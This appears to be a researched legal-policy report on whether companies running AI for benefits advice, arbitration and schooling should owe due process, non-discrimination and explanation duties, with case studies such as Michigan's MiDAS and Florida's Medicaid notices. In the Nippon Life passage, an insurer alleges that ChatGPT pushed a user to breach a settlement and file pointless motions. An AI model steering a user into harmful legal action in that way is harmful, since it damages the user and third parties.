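# Should AI Providers That Deliver Quasi-Public Services Carry Public-Law Duties?

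## What would it mean for an AI provider to carry public-law duties?

Public law governs how the state treats the people under its authority. In the United States, an agency that plans to stop someone's benefit must usually warn them, give its reasons and hear their side, and the Constitution forbids it to discriminate by race or religion. A private company owes its customers much less. It must keep its contracts, take reasonable care and obey any statutes that cover its business. Companies now build AI systems that calculate benefits for agencies, tell people what they qualify for, help settle disputes and teach children. Lawyers disagree about whether those companies should owe people what a public body would owe them.

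The public-law duties at issue are due process, non-discrimination and explanation. A quasi-public service is one that a private company supplies but that people ordinarily get from the state, or need to exercise their rights against the state.

### A wrong decision and wrong advice

Take two people who live on Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the federal payment for poor people who are old, blind or disabled. The Social Security Administration, which runs the programme, writes to the first man that his payments will stop because he has too much in the bank. The agency is wrong, since the account belongs to his sister. Under the staff instructions in the Social Security Administration's *Due Process Protections* (2025), he has 60 days to appeal. He can ask for a formal conference, where he may examine the file, bring witnesses and cross-examine. If he appeals within 10 days his payments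 run on without a break, and if he appeals later within the 60 days the agency continues or restores them until it decides this first appeal. (The underlying regulation, *Notice of intended action affecting recipient's payment status*, is less generous: after the tenth day he would need a good excuse to keep the money coming.)

The second recipient gets the same mistaken letter, asks a chatbot what to do, and is told that she has six months to appeal. She waits four months, and by then the payments have stopped and the deadline has passed. The agency can excuse a late appeal, and the Social Security Administration's *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* (1980) lists the usual grounds, including serious illness, poor English and wrong information from the agency. A chatbot's error is not listed, but she could argue that it falls under the catch-all for "unusual or unavoidable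 circumstances", although the letter gave the right date. She can complain or sue, but she cannot demand a hearing or reasons from the company behind the chatbot.

The position is clearer for someone who puts off applying because of bad advice. In an example from the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, an employee wrongly tells a Ms. Jones that her savings make her ineligible. When she later applies, the agency can treat her application as if she had filed it on the day she got the bad advice. If a chatbot had given her the same answer, she would lose the benefits for the months in between, because the rule covers only misinformation from the agency's own employees. The agency's staff guidance, *Misinformation* (2023), excludes advice from private agencies and most other government bodies, and even general information on the agency's own website.

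This contrast is easy to overstate. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder on a federal disability annuity, drove a school bus part-time and asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing the annuity. They told him a rule that Congress had already changed and gave him an out-of-date official form. He took on overtime, earned too much and lost six months of his annuity, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to make the government pay him, because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised. The justices also feared that liability for bad advice would lead agencies to give less advice.

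The two SSI recipients differ in whether they faced an agency or a company, and also in that he faced a decision while she took advice. American government owes people a good deal before it takes away a benefit, but rather little when it misinforms them about one. Ms. Jones has her remedy only because Congress wrote it into the Social Security Act. Anyone who wants chatbot companies to answer for wrong advice as a public body would has to consider that public bodies seldom answer for it.

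### Due process

Procedural due process is the constitutional right to notice and a fair chance to be heard before the state takes a person's life, liberty or property. For benefits, the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New Yorkers sued because officials had cut off their welfare, or were about to, without a hearing. The city then adopted a procedure. A caseworker discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a letter set out the reasons for ending aid. The recipient then had seven days to request a review by a higher official and could submit a written statement. Recipients could get a full hearing only after their payments had stopped.

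The Court held that this fell short. A person who loses welfare by mistake has nothing to live on while the appeal runs, and the search for food and rent makes it harder to fight the case. The flaw lay in the form of the response: recipients could never appear before the official who decided, and many could not write well enough to make their case on paper. What the Court required, together with what New York already had, comes to this:

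- Notice in good time. The Court accepted seven days, while allowing that some cases would need longer.
- Reasons, given twice: the grounds for the proposed cut beforehand, and afterwards a statement of why the official decided as he did and on what evidence. A full legal opinion is unnecessary.
- A chance to respond in person, to question adverse witnesses and to bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one.
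- An impartial decider, who took no part in the decision under review.
- Later review, by an independent hearing officer and then a court. Because New York already offered this, the Court let the earlier hearing stay informal.

Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed ineligible, many of whom could never repay the money. He also objected that the majority had read its own idea of fairness into the Constitution.

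The Supreme Court gave more weight to cost six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. Eldridge had drawn disability insurance since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing, but his payments stopped, and he sued for the kind of hearing *Goldberg* required before any cut. The Court refused and set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much process a person is due.

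The first factor is the private interest at stake. Disability insurance does not depend on need, so the Court assumed that Eldridge would suffer less than a welfare recipient, even though it accepted that a worker whose benefits were wrongly terminated might wait more than a year for a final decision. The second is the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it. The Court reasoned that a paper procedure suits doctors' reports better than disputes about who is telling the truth. The parties offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants took to a hearing, and the Court treated neither figure as decisive. The third is the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would require. More hearings, and more payments to ineligible people in the meantime, might eventually leave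 less money for deserving claimants.

The Court did not weigh costs and benefits numerically, though its test can be read as calling for a safeguard when the harm it prevents is worth more than the safeguard costs, and one could even put money figures on both. The Court still left Eldridge with a good deal of process, including access to his file, a summary of the evidence against him, a chance to answer in writing and a full hearing later.

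The *Mathews* test does not fit companies neatly. Its third factor concerns public money, but a company's costs fall on its shareholders and customers unless it passes them on to the agency that hired it. In *Mathews*, the Court also gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgement of the officials Congress had put in charge of the programme. A software vendor has no such mandate, so a court would have less reason to trust its view of how much procedure is enough.

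### Non-discrimination and explanation

Non-discrimination covers three demands. Discrimination in treatment means applying a different rule to someone because of, say, race or sex. Discrimination in outcome, or disparate impact, means that a rule burdens one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania child-welfare service used to judge which families needed attention. People had referred Black families to the service more often, sometimes over something as minor as a missed doctor's appointment, so those families were likely to be overrepresented in the data. Discrimination in access concerns who can use the service at all. A benefits assistant that works well only in English, or only for people who write fluently, shuts out some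 of those who need it most, much as New York's paper procedure did in 1970.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection generally prohibits only intentional discrimination. Duties concerning unequal outcomes come from statutes. Holding an AI company to "the duties of a public body" would therefore not, by itself, require it to correct an unintended disparity.

An explanation duty is a duty to tell a person why a decision about them came out as it did, in enough detail for them to contest it. It differs from a duty to disclose how a system works. A claimant who has the source code may still not know which fact about her led to a cut in her benefits, whereas a letter stating "we recorded that you can bathe without help" lets her respond at once. But that letter would not help an auditor judge whether the system underestimates disabled people's needs in general. Both explanation and disclosure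 were missing in a West Virginia case that Katyal describes. A Medicaid vendor's proprietary algorithm cut the support of a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to keep living in her family home. The court found no information about which factors the algorithm used, and no "individualized rationale" for the result.

### Three positions a company can occupy

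The West Virginia vendor was a government contractor, meaning a company whose system makes or shapes decisions for a public agency that formally remains the decision-maker. The agency already owes the claimant due process, but Crawford and Schultz argue in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that a second set of duties on the vendor would not be redundant, because agencies tend to answer such challenges with "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand". In their account, a word processor leaves the reasoning to the official, whereas these vendors supply the "core logic" of the decision. The argument is strongest for the duty to explain a decision, which an agency may be unable to do without the vendor's help. It is weaker for the duty to hold a hearing, which the agency can do itself.

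A publicly funded provider is a private body that the state pays to deliver the service. The federal government, for example, pays Medicare Advantage insurers to cover older people's medical care. If an insurer's software predicts that a patient is ready to leave a nursing home and the insurer stops paying, the company has made that decision without going through a government official. The *Goldberg* list could apply to such a decision almost unchanged, but it is unclear whether the list binds the insurer.

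When someone asks ChatGPT for help with a claim, OpenAI is an independent provider, meaning one that sells or gives its service directly to people who use it in place of a public one. OpenAI doesn't decide the claim, so it is hard to say what a hearing would cover, unless the company cuts off the user's account. Duties to provide equal access and to show the basis for an answer are easier to apply. But the woman who missed the deadline most needed a correct answer, and accuracy is not strictly one of the three duties. On the other hand, no agency is there to put things right when the chatbot is wrong.

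### What private law already provides

Without any new duty, a person whom an AI service has harmed can turn to contract, negligence or consumer protection.

Contract law gives users little protection because the company writes the terms. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's terms of use that limits the company's total liability to the user's last twelve months of fees or $100, whichever is greater, so far as the law allows. Under that clause, someone who paid $20 a month and lost the $3,993 that Richmond lost could recover at most $240, and a free user could recover at most $100. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers to shift the risk to users, while ChatGPT continues to draft contracts on request.

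In negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her loss. American courts are more reluctant to allow claims for purely financial loss than for injury. Consumer-protection law forbids companies to mislead people about what they sell, and state authorities can often enforce it themselves. Both kinds of claim have succeeded against technology companies. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes two verdicts from March 2026: $375 million in penalties against Meta in New Mexico for misleading consumers about safety, and $6 million against Meta and YouTube in California for negligent design. It calls the legal setup identical to that of a pending suit over ChatGPT's legal advice. That seems too strong, because the harms in the Meta cases were addiction, damage to mental health and danger to children, which are quite different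 from the harm of a wrong answer about a legal claim.

The pending suit is the closest thing so far to a test. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon Life, a private insurer, and that Nippon says ChatGPT then pushed her to breach the settlement and file dozens of pointless motions. The plaintiff is the insurer, not the woman who took the advice. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists Nippon's claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law. In May 2026, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse the chatbot.

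Even a successful private claim comes after the harm is done and mostly results in money. It would not have kept the second recipient's payments going while she argued her case, which was the most important protection in *Goldberg*.

### Four routes to further duties

The Constitution is the most direct route to imposing public-law duties, and the narrowest. Under the state action doctrine, most constitutional rights bind only the government and private parties whose conduct counts as the government's, for instance because they perform a function that traditionally only the state performed. A company whose conduct counts in this way is a state actor, and people can sue it under Section 1983, the federal statute for violations of federal rights under colour of state law.

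Legislators can write a statute to cover any of the three positions and choose its duties one by one, as Congress did for people in Ms. Jones's situation. When Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to Legal.io's *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

Under a licensing system, the state forbids anyone to practise a trade without permission and attaches conditions to that permission, so a regulator can act before anyone has proved a loss. Existing licensing law is too crude for this purpose. If Nippon's unlicensed-practice claim succeeded, it would stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice altogether, although many of its users need advice with some duties attached.

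An agency that buys an AI system can use the procurement contract, without any new law, to require the vendor to keep records, give reasons for each decision and submit to audits. It can put similar terms in its agreements with the providers it funds. But the claimant is not a party to the procurement contract and usually cannot enforce it if the agency does not act on a breach. Procurement contracts also do not cover companies that deal directly with the public and sell nothing to the state.

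## Where is AI taking the place of courts, benefits advisers and schools?

By late 2026, AI had taken over a good deal of advice and some teaching, but very little judging. Where American and English institutions use software to help settle disputes, a person still signs the decision. But someone who asks a chatbot about a benefit may never speak to an official. Pupils at one public school in Arizona learn reading and maths mainly from software.

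### Courts and arbitration

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it, and courts will enforce the result, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading American provider, opened a service called the AI Arbitrator in November 2025. It takes only construction disputes between two parties, and only those that need no live witnesses. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes how a case proceeds:

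1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and each side confirms or corrects the summary.
2. The software writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues. The parties can comment on it, and their comments go to a human arbitrator.
3. The software analyses each key issue. The arbitrator can edit the issues and respond to the analysis.
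4. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it where necessary and issues it.

The parties never see the analysis in step 3 or the draft award in step 4. They can correct the software's summary of their arguments but not its reasoning, and they cannot tell how much of the final award the arbitrator contributed. The AAA stresses that a human always decides. That is formally true, but an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may defer to it. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong. Data on how often arbitrators change the software's proposed outcome would help show how much they defer to it.

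The service has had little use so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued a single award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The advertised savings therefore deserve some caution. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers cases that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but it had published the same figures before the launch, as results of "early testing", in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the AAA gives a larger time saving, from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, which would be a cut of 40–50%.

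A builder who dislikes the idea can insist on ordinary arbitration. The AAA told Bloomberg Government that it eventually expects the service to spread to consumer and employment disputes. This safeguard would be weaker there, because the company usually writes the arbitration clause and the customer or worker can only accept or refuse it.

Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as bias or misconduct, and they generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government he doubted that an invented citation would be enough by itself to overturn an award. In the first American test case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff alleged that an American Arbitration Association arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the petition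 in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the allegation.

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a claim for C$1,225,000 that a Quebec health authority allegedly owed a clinic. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late, but every legal authority in his award was fictitious. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. It accepted that minor use of AI might be harmless, but held that arbitrators must not delegate the drafting of their awards to anyone else, including an AI tool. The American Arbitration Association's service delegates the first draft to AI with both parties' consent, so it is hard to say whether one of its awards would survive in Quebec.

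A California law signed on 30 September 2026 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The AAA opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* argued that an earlier draft would keep the AI Arbitrator out of California. The final law kept the ban on delegation, so that argument is still somewhat persuasive, but a court might decide that drafting is not part of the decisionmaking process if the arbitrator properly checks the draft. Horton also thinks federal arbitration law could override a categorical state ban.

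Public courts in England and Wales mostly use AI for preparation and administration rather than for deciding cases. The Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit has piloted automatic transcription in the immigration tribunal. SUD.UA's *Judges in the UK Will Get AI Assistants to Prepare Criminal Cases* (2026), citing the Telegraph, describes a Crown Court pilot in which AI will research cases for judges and identify those ready for trial, but will take no part in decisions. Another pilot helps staff schedule hearings. Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026) records that the government will evaluate the scheduling pilot on staff effort, timeliness, consistency, accuracy, use of court capacity and feedback from the people who operate it. None of those measures would show whether some groups wait longer than others. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice*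 (2026) likewise found that AI is spreading across the justice system faster than independent evidence about its effects on the public.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, predicted in an April 2026 speech that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges" (Local Government Lawyer, *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"*). He added that judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already use AI extensively to inform their decisions (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). He still regards judging as different in kind from other decisions, such as a government's calculation of someone's pension.

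### Advice

AI has gone furthest in taking the place of human advisers. Vos said in early 2026 that almost everyone who litigates without a lawyer now uses AI (Jacqueline So, 2026, *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*). This is a judge's impression, not a survey finding, but it is plausible because many of these people would otherwise get no advice.

England has licensed a small part of this activity. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm it has approved to provide services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. A client uploads an invoice and a contract, and the software writes the demand for payment, prepares the court claim and guides the client through the small-claims process up to trial. Before authorising the firm, the SRA checked its safeguards.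 The software cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes the first reported victory for Garfield, an AI-powered law firm. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, sued a client for £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield's software supported her from the first letter onwards and drafted four witness statements, but the case depended on an oral agreement, and a human barrister argued it. Scottish Legal News' *England* adds that the hearing took three hours and the court dismissed a counterclaim. Garfield reports more than 600 claims started and over £500,000 recovered or resolved. Those totals do not show how many claims failed, or how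 many clients would have got their money by filling in the forms themselves.

Garfield's clients are mostly pursuing private debts, so the firm replaces a lawyer more than a public service. LawFairy comes closer to a quasi-public service. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the SRA authorised it in February 2026 to advise on visas, sponsorship and citizenship, all matters in which the client has to deal with the state. Thomas found no other country that takes the SRA's approach. California's new law, by contrast, forbids attorneys to delegate the practice of law to generative AI, so a firm built like Garfield would probably struggle to operate there.

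Governments also run their own assistants. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI software, to answer questions about city rules for businesses. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site, found that it was giving advice that would lead people to break the law. The chatbot answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. The city kept it online with warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would drop it. A landlord who had followed its advice would probably have had little claim against the city, much as Richmond had none against the federal government.

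Britain was more hesitant about releasing its assistant to the public. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions using information from the government's website, and tested it with a limited number of users. It reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% of them found the answers useful, but that accuracy fell short of what a government site needs.

Most people who want a quick answer can ask a general chatbot. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, tested chatbots' accuracy on voting, another subject on which people would normally consult an official. Its study *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found fault with 29% of answers to generic questions in English. Over half of the faulty answers were incomplete or unclear. ISD judged that 12% of all the answers could mislead a voter in a way that affected their ability to vote. One model, Muse Spark,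 twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The error rate for benefits advice could well be higher. A registration deadline is the same for nearly everyone in a state and appears on an official website, while SSI eligibility depends on savings, income and living arrangements that the person may not think to mention. But a chatbot can prompt the person for those details, and it is available when the office is closed. A fair comparison would also need the error rate of the agency's telephone line.

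### Schools

Unbound Academy is a charter school, meaning that the state funds it and a private organisation runs it. Arizona's charter board approved it by four votes to three in December 2024, and it opened in autumn 2025. It is free and cannot choose its pupils. The school uses 2 Hour Learning, a model from a network of private schools called Alpha. Pupils spend about two hours a day on core subjects with software that adapts to them, and the afternoon in workshops on practical skills. Adults called guides motivate them but do not teach the lessons.

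In its application, Unbound set targets for the share of pupils who would reach proficiency in the first year's state tests. Meyer, in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, compares them with the results:

| Subject | Baseline in the application | First-year target | First-year result | Arizona average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |
| Maths | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |

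These are preliminary scores from a single year, and the pupils may have started well below the baseline that the application assumed. Without scores for the same children before and after, nobody can say how much they learned. Still, the school missed its own targets by 37 and 50 percentage points, and only a very unusual intake could make the maths result look good.

An earlier attempt in Texas also had poor results. According to The Texas Tribune and ProPublica, an Alpha leader told state officials that a struggling Austin charter school had gone from mostly failing the state exams to a pass rate of 50–60% after adopting the software. In the state's published results, the share of students who passed at the lowest level rose from 19% to 21%, while the share working at their grade level fell from 10% to zero. The state had been considering closing the school before Alpha arrived, and later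 closed it.

Alpha's private campuses report much better scores, but they choose their pupils. Most charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year. Meyer found that Alpha asks applicants' parents to confirm that their child functions "within a typical range of ability and independence" and has not been suspended or expelled from any school. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the test Alpha relies on, told Scientific American that Alpha's results may reflect who attends the school (*Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*).

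Teaching by software can still work. Scientific American describes a randomised experiment in a Harvard physics course in which students with an AI tutor had median gains more than twice those of students in an active-learning class. But Harvard students are not typical of school pupils. A review of 28 studies covering nearly 5,000 school pupils found that AI tutoring generally helped, though it had almost no advantage over tutoring software without AI.

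Alpha also sought public money in Texas, but the State Board of Education rejected its charter application in summer 2025. One member said he was sceptical of the gains Alpha claimed. Officials in other states raised similar doubts, and some asked how the model would serve pupils who were behind, disabled or still learning English. By March 2026 Alpha had applied in at least ten states, and only Arizona had approved its application.

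Texas was meanwhile starting a voucher programme to help pay private-school fees. The legislature put the state comptroller, the chief financial officer, in charge of it. The comptroller checked only whether a school operated in Texas, was accredited, had been open for two years and gave annual standardised tests. The office accepted most of Alpha's 30-odd Texas campuses. A spokesman told the reporters that the board's earlier objections were not relevant, because his office's job was to apply the criteria in the law. Julie Pickren, a board member who had voted for Alpha's charter, welcomed the outcome and thanked the company for finding another way to serve children. Alpha's co-founder MacKenzie Price and her husband had given over $2 million to Texas politicians and committees that backed or oversaw the programme.

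Whether a school is charter or private affects what the public can find out. Private schools don't have to share their internal data, but Unbound, as a charter school, must publish its board's minutes and papers. Meyer found the test scores in a slideshow for the board. But charter status has not secured independent oversight. Officials in other states objected that the Prices planned to sit on the boards of schools that would pay their companies. In Arizona, Price's husband promised in 2024 that independent members would soon form a majority of the board, and in June 2026 both Prices were still on it.

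### Where each system fits

The three positions from the previous section cover these systems, though some fit awkwardly.

| System | Who can overrule it | Public alternative | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | The human arbitrator, then a court on narrow grounds | A court, unless a contract requires arbitration | Independent provider |
| Garfield | The client, and the solicitors who answer for it | Using the small-claims court without help | Independent provider |
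| English court pilots | Judges and court staff | None needed, since the court remains in charge | Government contractor, if a company supplies the software |
| MyCity | City officials | City staff | Government contractor (Microsoft) |
| General chatbots | Nobody, before the user acts | The agency itself | Independent provider |
| Unbound Academy | Its board and Arizona's charter board | District schools | Publicly funded provider |
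| Alpha's private campuses | The company; parents can only withdraw | District schools | Independent provider, or publicly funded for voucher pupils |

The AI Arbitrator is unusual among the independent providers' services because the losing party must obey its award, whereas a chatbot's user can ignore its advice. The *Goldberg* requirements of reasons and an impartial decision-maker therefore make more sense for the AAA than for OpenAI, even though the AAA has no public funding or mandate.

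Alpha could end up in all three positions. It is also beginning to test its model in two public schools in Houston and one in Springfield, Massachusetts. There, the school district remains responsible for the pupils, and Alpha is closest to a contractor. Children in Houston's public schools, at Unbound and at a private campus might all use much the same software. If it wrongly held back a child in a Houston public school, the child could complain to the district, while a fee-paying pupil's parents would have to rely mainly on their contract with Alpha. A child's options at Unbound would depend partly on whether a charter school counts as part of the state, which American courts have not settled.

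## What happened when American agencies automated benefits decisions?

AI is still new to courts and schools, but American welfare agencies have relied on software to decide eligibility for about twenty years, and private companies built much of it. The agencies already owed people due process, so their record gives some idea of what such a duty achieves. The duty exposed several serious failures, but usually years late, after people had lost money or medical care.

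Most of these systems were rule-based: they followed instructions that people had written out in advance and did not learn from data.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, partly to catch people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. Five claimants later sued. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes the process:

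1. The software compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported, and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had opted for electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used the post had 14.
3. If no answer arrived, the claimant was by default guilty of intentional fraud. If she did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even when she had indicated that she did not mean to mislead anyone.
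4. The software issued two notices with the same title and form number, plus a bill. One notice explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The other accused the claimant of misleading the agency, without giving its grounds for thinking that she had done so on purpose.
5. She had 30 days to appeal. After that the software demanded payment and seized her tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished her wages, which means that it took money directly from her pay.

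MiDAS could not distinguish lies from mistakes. The agency's new questionnaire also made people less likely to reply, because it left out the facts behind the suspicion and did not warn that failing to reply would count as fraud. CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that managed the project, had recommended clearer wording and review of the software's proposed decisions by a human examiner. But it had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

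Patti Jo Cahoo drew unemployment benefits from January to June 2013. Her former employer told the agency that she had left voluntarily, which could make her ineligible. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She did not respond. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and billed her about $35,000, which included $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380.

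Cahoo's case had weaknesses. She admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and ignored letters in her online account because she was no longer claiming benefits. Her testimony also suggests that she knew about some of the debt earlier than she had alleged. But ignoring messages about an old claim is weak evidence that someone lied in it, and MiDAS treated it as conclusive.

On CSG's advice, the agency also averaged people's wages when it lacked better information. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaged over the quarter, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits. Another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice that put her earnings at $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency demanded that she repay $362 for each week, $4,706 in all,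 and added a penalty of four times that total, $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency, but she was going through bankruptcy at the time, so it is hard to know how much weight the admission deserves. Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar averaging on a much larger scale.

CSG and FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS, argued that agency staff had decided most of the five cases. The judge replied that staff applied the same "logic trees", or branching rules, as the software, and that those rules required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer. Requiring a human to make the decision would therefore have achieved little unless that person was free to depart from the rules. (Whether the two companies were themselves state actors is a separate question.)

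### How often MiDAS was wrong

In a review it completed in 2017, Michigan reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that its MiDAS software had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. These results are better evidence of MiDAS's error rate than the usual figure of 93%, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* gives only as an allegation from the claimants' complaint.

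A reversal does not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. Kristen Mendyk, another of the five plaintiffs, conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. Staff may also have handled different kinds of cases than the software did, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure the value of human involvement well. Still, 44% is a terrible error rate for an accusation that can carry a fourfold penalty.

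The legal response was slow. Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and nobody had acted on his advice. The state's Auditor General published a critical report in June 2015. In August the agency's director turned off the automatic findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September the US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes, warned her that federal rules required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations. She replied that her staff had found no such requirement. The department formally found a violation in November, about two years after the launch and three months after the agency had stopped.

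Lawsuits did more to repair the damage. In one, Michigan agreed to suspend collection and review its old findings. In another, it agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to people whose money it had wrongly taken. The state also passed a law prohibiting fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### Florida's Medicaid notices

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. That condition ended in March 2023, and over the next year Florida rechecked the eligibility of more than four million people. Chianne D., whose toddler has cystic fibrosis, learned only a few days beforehand that her family would lose coverage. In August 2023, she and other parents sued on behalf of everyone the state had dropped for having too much income without telling them what income it had counted.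 The class came to include about 500,000 people whose coverage had ended.

Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled for the families on 6 January 2026, after a six-day trial in the summer of 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) has 273 pages, many of which interpret the notices. The state's eligibility system centres on a 1991 mainframe that the consulting firm Deloitte maintains. The mainframe calculated a person's countable income and compared it with the limit for their category. If the income was too high, it then tested them for Medically Needy, a much more limited programme that covers people only in months when their medical bills pass a set amount. When it ran this second test, it deleted the first calculation, along with the code for "your income is too high".

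A case worker then had to enter a reason by hand. The state had 86 codes for telling people they were ineligible, and staff got little training in what the codes meant. With one of these codes, some staff told people who were losing full coverage that they remained eligible for Medicaid under a different coverage group. A senior official explained that "sometimes your fingers do the talking".

The notices left out the recipient's income, household size and the income limit. They sometimes named relatives whose coverage was not ending, and some cited a rule about cash assistance, a different programme. They also wrongly warned that anyone who kept their benefits during an appeal and then lost the appeal would have to repay them. After the families sued, the state corrected this warning and explained how to ask for an urgent hearing. Such requests then rose from one or two a month to as many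 as ten a week. This is a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests many people will use a right once a letter tells them how.

Florida argued that due process does not require a notice to include individual facts. According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), a fact sheet from one of the groups that represented the families, the state said that the law presumes people know the rules and that they could get more information by phone or at a local office. But Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026) report in *Case Explainer*, also written for the families' side, that the phone line blocked 54% of calls and often kept people waiting for more than an hour. When Kimber Taylor got through, the agent told her that she earned too much, even though she had recently given birth and she and her baby were entitled to coverage whatever she earned.

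The state also objected that the trial had covered four mistakes out of four million decisions. The judge had no overall error rate, so she relied on the many ways errors could occur, such as a case worker mistyping someone's income, entering weekly pay as fortnightly, or counting gross pay without subtracting deductions. Nobody knows how many of the 500,000 people were eligible. The families did not need to prove that number, because the right at issue was the chance to find out whether they were eligible. But for the same reason, the judge declined to restore everyone's coverage at once.

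Instead, she barred Florida from ending anyone's family Medicaid on income grounds unless the notice says whose coverage is ending and gives the household size, countable income and category the state used. The state must also explain any change of category and link to a usable table of income limits. Within 60 days, it had to send corrected notices to the people it had already dropped and give them a chance to appeal and have their coverage restored while they waited. The order covers the officials' agents and anyone acting in concert with them, which probably includes Deloitte, although the duty remains the state's.

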